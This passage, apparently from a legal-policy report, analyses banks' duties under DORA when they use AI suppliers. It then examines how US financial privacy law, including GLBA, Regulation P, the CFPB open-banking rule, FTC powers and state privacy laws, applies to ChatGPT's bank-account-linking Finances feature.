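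Banco Almenar's legal assistant is probably not critical, because nine lawyers could go back to answering questions by hand, though more slowly. A customer assistant that many people rely on to block stolen cards is harder to classify, and depends on whether the phone line could cope without it. The classification can change as staff lose the habit of working without the tool, so the bank should review it each year.

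OpenAI's GDPR addendum wouldn't satisfy DORA on its own. It allows one audit a year, possibly replaced by a summary, which falls short of the unrestricted access DORA requires. Its deletion and return clause covers only personal data, while DORA also requires the return of other data. Suppliers commonly fill such gaps with an additional document. The translation company DeepL has a *DORA Addendum* that works with its main agreement and data processing agreement to meet the law's requirements. Microsoft has published a guide that matches its contracts to DORA's clauses.

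For critical functions, the bank also needs a tested exit plan. This may be the hardest duty for a bank with thousands of custom GPTs, because their instructions and uploaded documents are in a format made for one company's product, and another model may respond differently to the same instructions. A realistic test would move 20 of the most important GPTs to a different provider and check their answers to real questions.

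DORA lets supervisors oversee the largest suppliers directly. The European Supervisory Authorities designate suppliers as critical, based partly on how many financial firms depend on them and how hard they would be to replace. One of the authorities leads oversight of each critical supplier. It can demand information, inspect premises and make recommendations. A supplier that won't cooperate with its requests faces daily penalties of up to 1 per cent of average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to stop using the supplier.

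DORA's first list of critical technology providers, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank that buys a model through one of those clouds therefore has a supplier under direct European oversight. Under that list, a bank buying directly from OpenAI or Anthropic would have to rely on its own audits. A bank keeps all its duties even when its supplier is on the list, and DORA requires measures in proportion to the bank's size and risks. A small savings bank with 40 ChatGPT accounts can do much less than BBVA, but it must still record the contract in its register.

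## Bank accounts linked to ChatGPT: where financial privacy law may stop

Banco Almenar decides whether OpenAI receives Marta Soler's records, but customers in the United States can now send OpenAI their own records. On 15 May 2026, OpenAI launched Finances, a feature that connects a person's bank, card, loan and investment accounts to ChatGPT. It works through Plaid, a company that carries account data between banks and apps, and supports more than 12,000 institutions, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026).

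The bank hasn't hired OpenAI in this arrangement, so no bank contract limits what OpenAI does with the data. The customer's protection depends largely on whether OpenAI has duties of its own under financial privacy law.

OpenAI first offered the feature only to US subscribers on its Pro plan, and had added the cheaper Plus plan by 25 June. OpenAI's current help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*, also lists the Free and Go plans. Perplexity, an AI search company, added a similar Plaid link the day before OpenAI did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT to see your bank account*. The same legal questions therefore apply to at least one competitor.

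### What ChatGPT sees and what it keeps

ChatGPT can access balances, transactions, investments and debts, but not full account numbers. It sorts the transactions and shows the user's spending, subscriptions, upcoming bills and net worth. It can't move money, pay bills, make trades or change account settings. Users can separately connect their credit report from Experian, a credit bureau, which sends an updated report and score every month.

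ChatGPT also saves details that users mention about their finances, such as a debt to their parents or rent they split with a partner. OpenAI calls these details "financial memories", and ChatGPT uses them in later conversations about money.

Disconnecting an account removes some of this information but not all of it.

| Information | When OpenAI or Plaid deletes it |
|---|---|
| Synced account data at OpenAI | Within 30 days of disconnection |
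| Data at Plaid from the ChatGPT connection | Within 30 days of disconnection, though Plaid may keep some where the law permits |
| Experian report data at OpenAI | Within 30 days of disconnecting Experian |
| Financial memories | When the user deletes them separately |
| Saved chats | Normally within 30 days after the user deletes them |

Users can also open a temporary chat, in which ChatGPT doesn't access linked accounts or save memories.

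OpenAI may train on conversations about linked accounts unless the user has opted out through the general ChatGPT training setting. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), updated in September, also counts data from connected services as "Content", which OpenAI may use for training. That wording could cover transactions the user never asks about, although the help page mentions only conversations. Deleting a chat doesn't remove any version that OpenAI has already separated from the user's account and stripped of identifying details for training.

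### One payment from the bank to a saved chat

Suppose Ana Ruiz, still looking for work, links her checking account to a free ChatGPT account. One of her transactions is a $120 payment to Harbor Street Counseling.

| Stage | Does GLBA apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The bank records the payment | Yes | The bank is a financial institution and the record is NPI |
| The bank sends the record to Plaid | Yes, but the bank needn't offer an opt-out | Ruiz asked for the transfer |
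| Plaid holds the record | Almost certainly | Plaid's main business is processing financial data |
| Plaid sends the record to OpenAI | Almost certainly, to Plaid's disclosure | Ruiz asked for this transfer too |
| ChatGPT stores and categorises it | Unsettled | OpenAI may or may not be a financial institution |
| ChatGPT repeats it in a saved answer | Unsettled | The same uncertainty applies, and the answer now has its own retention period |

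Ruiz asks, "Why am I short every month?" ChatGPT replies that counselling costs her $480 a month. If she disconnects the account on 1 June, OpenAI should delete the synced transactions by 1 July. The answer about counselling stays in her chat history until she deletes it, though she could easily believe that disconnecting had removed everything.

Ruiz might also tell ChatGPT, "I owe my parents $5,000." Because no bank supplied that fact, GLBA covers it only if OpenAI is itself a financial institution. In that case, the sentence is NPI because a customer provided it to obtain a financial service.

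### When the customer asks for the transfer

Regulation P lets a bank disclose NPI "with the consent or at the direction of the consumer", so the bank doesn't have to offer Ruiz an opt-out before sending her transactions to Plaid. OpenAI works for Ruiz and is not the bank's service provider, so the bank has no duty to vet it or sign a contract with it. The bank still has to secure its own systems and the connection to Plaid.

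The exception for directed transfers also triggers Regulation P's limit on reuse, so the permitted uses depend on what Ruiz directed. She wanted help with her budget, which training a future model doesn't provide. A Plaid spokesperson told American Banker that Plaid shares data only for "specific, approved purposes" and with consumers' consent (*OpenAI launches Plaid integration for ChatGPT Pro users*), which supports a narrow interpretation of what she directed.

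OpenAI could reply that Ruiz consented to training because she also accepted its terms, which allow training unless she opts out. That would be a generous interpretation of a general setting she may have last looked at before account linking existed. OpenAI would have a much better argument if it asked her about training on the screen where she links her account.

OpenAI might also argue that the reuse limit never applies. Ruiz is entitled to her own records and can give them to anyone, just as she could paste a bank statement into a chatbot. On this view, Plaid collects the records as her agent, so the bank has disclosed them to her. The argument is reasonable for a statement she downloads herself but weaker for a continuing feed that passes directly between companies. No known ruling decides the point.

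Her direction may also expose someone else's information. Rosanna Bellini, an assistant professor at New York University, warned that linking joint or custodial accounts can reveal a spouse's or child's finances without their consent, according to NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT Is Ready to Connect to Your Bank Accounts*. Regulation P's exception refers to "the consumer" and doesn't specify whether one joint holder can direct a transfer for both. If Ruiz shared the checking account with her brother, he might never learn that OpenAI had records of his purchases.

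### Is OpenAI a financial institution?

Under GLBA, a financial institution is an institution whose business is engaging in financial activities. The list of these activities comes from the rules on what companies that own banks may do. It extends beyond banking to processing financial data, giving financial advice, tax planning, and providing consumers with educational material on managing their money.

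Under the FTC's rules, a company must also be "significantly engaged" in such activities to count as a financial institution. The agency has told businesses to consider whether they have a formal arrangement for the activity and how often they do it. For example, a shop that issues its own credit card qualifies, but a grocer that occasionally cashes customers' cheques doesn't.

OpenAI arguably qualifies as a financial institution. It has built a permanent Finances page and arranged for Plaid and Experian to supply the data. It processes that data and advises people on debts, savings and investments. In May, it said that more than 200 million people a month were asking ChatGPT about money. OpenAI's service also closely resembles an example of a financial institution that the FTC gave in its first privacy rule in 2000, which described an internet company that gathers a person's online accounts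 on one website for that person to view.

OpenAI states that ChatGPT is not a registered investment adviser or a fiduciary, meaning someone legally bound to put a client's interests first. Those statements may matter under securities law, but GLBA's list covers more than registered advisers, so a company can have a duty to protect people's privacy even if it has no duty to give them good investment advice.

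The case against applying financial privacy law to OpenAI is that its business is general-purpose AI. People also ask ChatGPT about recipes, illnesses and homework, and answering questions about a subject doesn't put the company in that business. OpenAI had more than 1 billion weekly users by August, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), so people asking about money are a minority, and those who link accounts are presumably a smaller one.

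OpenAI could also cite *American Bar Association v. FTC*, a 2005 decision in which a federal appeals court stopped the FTC from treating lawyers as financial institutions. Some lawyers do tax planning and handle house sales, both of which are on the list, but the court refused to extend the law's definition to the legal profession. OpenAI might argue that its money features are just as incidental to its main work.

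The argument that OpenAI qualifies is stronger for linked accounts. The 2005 case concerned a profession that states had long regulated, and the court doubted that Congress had meant to bring it under a banking law. OpenAI, by contrast, chose to offer a product that does what the FTC described in 2000. The feature is now open to free users, so it is hard to call it occasional or incidental. The argument is much weaker when someone only asks ChatGPT how a mortgage works, since almost any general chatbot can answer that.

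OpenAI's plans would strengthen the case further. At launch, OpenAI described plans to work with Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, to let users check their odds of getting a credit card and apply for it inside ChatGPT. A company that brings borrowers and card issuers together looks like one of the "finders" that the Safeguards Rule covers.

#### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI doesn't mention GLBA in its help page or launch post for the feature, or say there whether it considers itself a financial institution. Its *Terms & policies* page, an index of its legal documents, lists separate privacy notices for its Health and Wallet features but none for Finances. A financial institution would have to give users who link accounts a GLBA privacy notice. OpenAI could provide one inside the app, so its absence from the index doesn't prove that users get no notice.

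#### What would change if it qualified

OpenAI would need to follow the Safeguards Rule, including its breach-reporting deadline, and Regulation P's opt-out rules.

Users would easily notice the Safeguards Rule's requirement for multi-factor authentication, which seems to cover customers who log in as well as staff. OpenAI currently makes this authentication optional. The Qualified Individual could approve an equivalent control, but a password alone probably wouldn't be enough.

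GLBA would place fewer limits on how OpenAI uses the data internally. Apart from the reuse limit, Regulation P wouldn't stop OpenAI from training on something Ruiz typed or using it to choose an advertisement.

### Advertising, account theft and other objections

In The Record's *Experts warn of privacy risks*, Ridhi Shetty of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said that financial data can reveal a person's habits, vulnerabilities and relationships even without full account numbers. The payment to Harbor Street Counseling is an example. Shetty also noted that OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether the data could eventually support advertising, "despite the obvious incentives to do so."

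Those incentives have grown. When Shetty spoke, only Pro users, who don't see ads, could link accounts. Free and Go users, who do see ads, can now use Finances too. By the end of August, ads in ChatGPT were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company chooses ads partly from the current conversation. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats and memories. It doesn't place ads near sensitive topics "including personal health, mental health, or politics", a list that doesn't name personal finance. OpenAI lets some financial companies advertise if they meet its criteria. So if Ruiz asked how to pay off her credit card, an ad for a loan could appear below the answer. The page doesn't address Finances, and OpenAI may treat those chats differently.

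OpenAI says advertisers never receive chats or memories and see only aggregate results, such as the number of clicks. This limits what advertisers learn, but a lender whose ad appears in conversations about debt can still guess that each person who clicks on it was discussing debt. Ruiz may also object to seeing loan offers based on her money troubles, even if the lender never learns her name.

A thief who takes over a ChatGPT account linked to a bank could see the victim's balances, debts, investments and goals in one place, which would help a fraudster pose convincingly as the bank. Diana Kelley, of the security company Noma Security, told The Record that a view-only connection is "meaningfully safer" than one that can move money. She advised users to turn on multi-factor authentication, review their memory settings and delete chats they no longer need.

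Among OpenAI's safeguards, read-only access and hidden account numbers make direct theft much harder, and separate deletion controls help people who know they exist. None of these measures prevents OpenAI itself from using the data in ways its terms allow, and a privacy law would normally address that use.

Chris Powell, head of deposits at Citizens Bank, told Money that sharing personal information with companies outside financial services is a concern because regulators oversee those companies' information sharing less closely. Banks have a commercial reason to say this, since their customers may turn to ChatGPT for advice. But a bank examiner can ask Ruiz's bank how it protects her transactions, and OpenAI has no comparable examiner for this feature.

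### The open-banking rule

The US has a rule that would address many of these objections, but the CFPB can't currently enforce it. Section 1033 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act gives consumers a right to their financial data. The CFPB's October 2024 rule under that section requires banks to share the data for free with apps the consumer authorizes.

Under the rule, an app would have to limit its collection, use and retention of the data to what is reasonably necessary for the product the consumer requested. Targeted advertising, cross-selling and selling the data would not count as part of that product. The app could use the data to improve the requested product. The consumer's permission would expire after a year unless the consumer renewed it.

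This would mean that OpenAI couldn't use Ruiz's bank transactions to choose a loan ad, but it could probably use them to improve how Finances sorts payments. Training a general-purpose model on them is harder to defend as "reasonably necessary" to improve a budgeting tool, although OpenAI would no doubt argue that a better model improves everything built on it.

The rule also requires authorized apps that GLBA doesn't cover to follow the FTC's Safeguards Rule, so the security question can be settled without deciding what kind of company OpenAI is. This is sensible, because Ruiz's transactions are equally sensitive whatever else the recipient sells.

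Even if the rule were in force, it would cover checking and savings accounts, credit cards and some payment services, but generally not mortgages or brokerage accounts, which Finances can also display. It also wouldn't cover the debt to Ruiz's parents, because Ruiz provided that information herself.

#### Its present status

A Kentucky bank and two banking groups sued the CFPB as soon as it issued the rule. The agency, under new leadership, then decided to reconsider the rule. In October 2025, a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing it until the agency finishes reconsidering it. The CFPB had already asked the public about fees, who may act for a consumer, data security and privacy, so the limits on secondary use could change along with the ban on fees.

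In August 2026, the administration was reviewing a new open-banking proposal, according to *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* (Berry, 2026). *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the CFPB was moving to let banks charge other companies for access to customers' data. Experts expected either banks or financial technology companies to sue, depending on the details of the fees, according to *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026).

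Fees also affect privacy. If banks charged Plaid for each request and Plaid passed the cost on, a company offering a free budgeting tool would have more reason to earn money from ads. But if fees made the tool too expensive to offer free, the company would receive data from fewer people. Whatever happens with fees, the CFPB should keep the limits on secondary use, because nothing else in federal law restricts advertising based on this data so directly.

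### What the FTC can do without GLBA

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices by most companies, whether or not they are financial institutions. Deception is the easier claim here because OpenAI has made specific promises. If OpenAI kept synced transactions for 90 days after disconnection, or trained on the chats of users who had opted out, the FTC could bring a case based on the broken promise.

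This power offers much less protection against uses that OpenAI discloses. If the privacy policy permits personalised ads and the user can turn them off, the FTC would struggle to show that anyone was misled. It might succeed if OpenAI mentioned an important use only in a long policy while its sign-up screen gave a different impression.

An unfairness claim requires a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Poor security that exposed thousands of bank histories could meet that test. The brother on a joint account might have a stronger argument than Ruiz that he couldn't reasonably avoid the injury, because he can't change the settings of a ChatGPT account that isn't his. He would still have to have suffered a substantial injury, and discomfort at the sharing might not be enough.

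The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of this kind. It can obtain an order that controls the company's future conduct and seek penalties if the company breaks it. An order would come after the disclosure and might bring Ruiz no money.

The CFPB has a similar power over companies that provide consumers with financial advice or financial data processing. The statute covers companies that offer these products even if finance is a small part of their business. OpenAI would find it harder to avoid this law by pointing to everything else ChatGPT does, though the power is useful only if the CFPB uses it.

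### How state laws treat the same record

Around 20 states have general privacy laws, which typically let residents see and delete their data and opt out of its sale or its use for targeted advertising. Most of these laws make an exception for GLBA, with some exempting entire financial institutions and others exempting only the data that GLBA covers.

| State's approach | If OpenAI isn't a financial institution | If OpenAI is one |
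|---|---|---|
| Exempts the institution, as in Texas and Virginia | State law applies to Ruiz's linked transactions and her other chats | OpenAI could argue that the state law doesn't apply to it at all |
| Exempts the data, as in California | State law probably applies to both | State law still applies to other chats, but not to data covered by GLBA |

If the account-linking feature alone made OpenAI a financial institution, OpenAI could claim an exemption from Texas and Virginia privacy law even for conversations about recipes and illnesses. The wording of those laws gives it a basis for that claim, though a court might refuse to extend the exemption that far. A privacy advocate who persuaded a regulator that GLBA applies to OpenAI could therefore weaken some users' state privacy rights.

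Exempting data is a better approach than exempting whole institutions for a company that does many things. In July 2026, Connecticut replaced its exemption for all GLBA institutions with narrower ones for GLBA data and for particular kinds of firm, such as banks. Montana made a similar change in 2025.

In states that exempt data subject to GLBA, OpenAI might be able to use the exemption even though it isn't a financial institution. If Regulation P's reuse limit applies to Ruiz's transactions at OpenAI, the company could claim that they are subject to GLBA and therefore exempt. It would then have to accept the reuse limit, which would make training on the transactions harder to justify.

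State laws often give extra protection to sensitive data, but an ordinary purchase may not qualify. California's definition includes account details combined with a password or code that gives access to the account. ChatGPT doesn't receive full account numbers, so a list of Ruiz's grocery purchases would probably fall outside that definition. Her counselling payments might qualify as health information if OpenAI analysed what they revealed about her, but OpenAI says it doesn't process sensitive data to infer characteristics about people.

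OpenAI gives users the usual rights to see, correct and delete their data, depending on where they live. The May version of its privacy policy also stated that it doesn't "sell" personal data but may share limited data with marketing partners to promote its own products elsewhere. Users can opt out of this sharing. In most states, only public officials can enforce the general privacy law. If OpenAI ignored Ruiz's deletion request, she could complain to her state's attorney general but usually couldn't sue under that law.

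### Proposals to update GLBA

In 2023, the House Financial Services Committee approved the Data Privacy Act, which would have amended GLBA to expressly cover data aggregators, the companies that collect account data. The bill would have regulated data collection as well as disclosure, and given people a right to have some of their data deleted. It expired with that Congress in January 2025.

The most disputed part of the bill would have overridden state laws. Financial firms that operate across the country favour one national standard over dozens of state versions. Privacy advocates generally want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. In July 2025, the committee's Republican leaders asked for views on a new update, including whether it should replace state rules.

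A new bill would help Ruiz most if its duties depended on the data, as the open-banking rule's duties do. If the bill only added "data aggregators" to the list of covered companies, it would clearly cover Plaid, but lawyers could argue for years about whether it also covered a chatbot that displays bank accounts.
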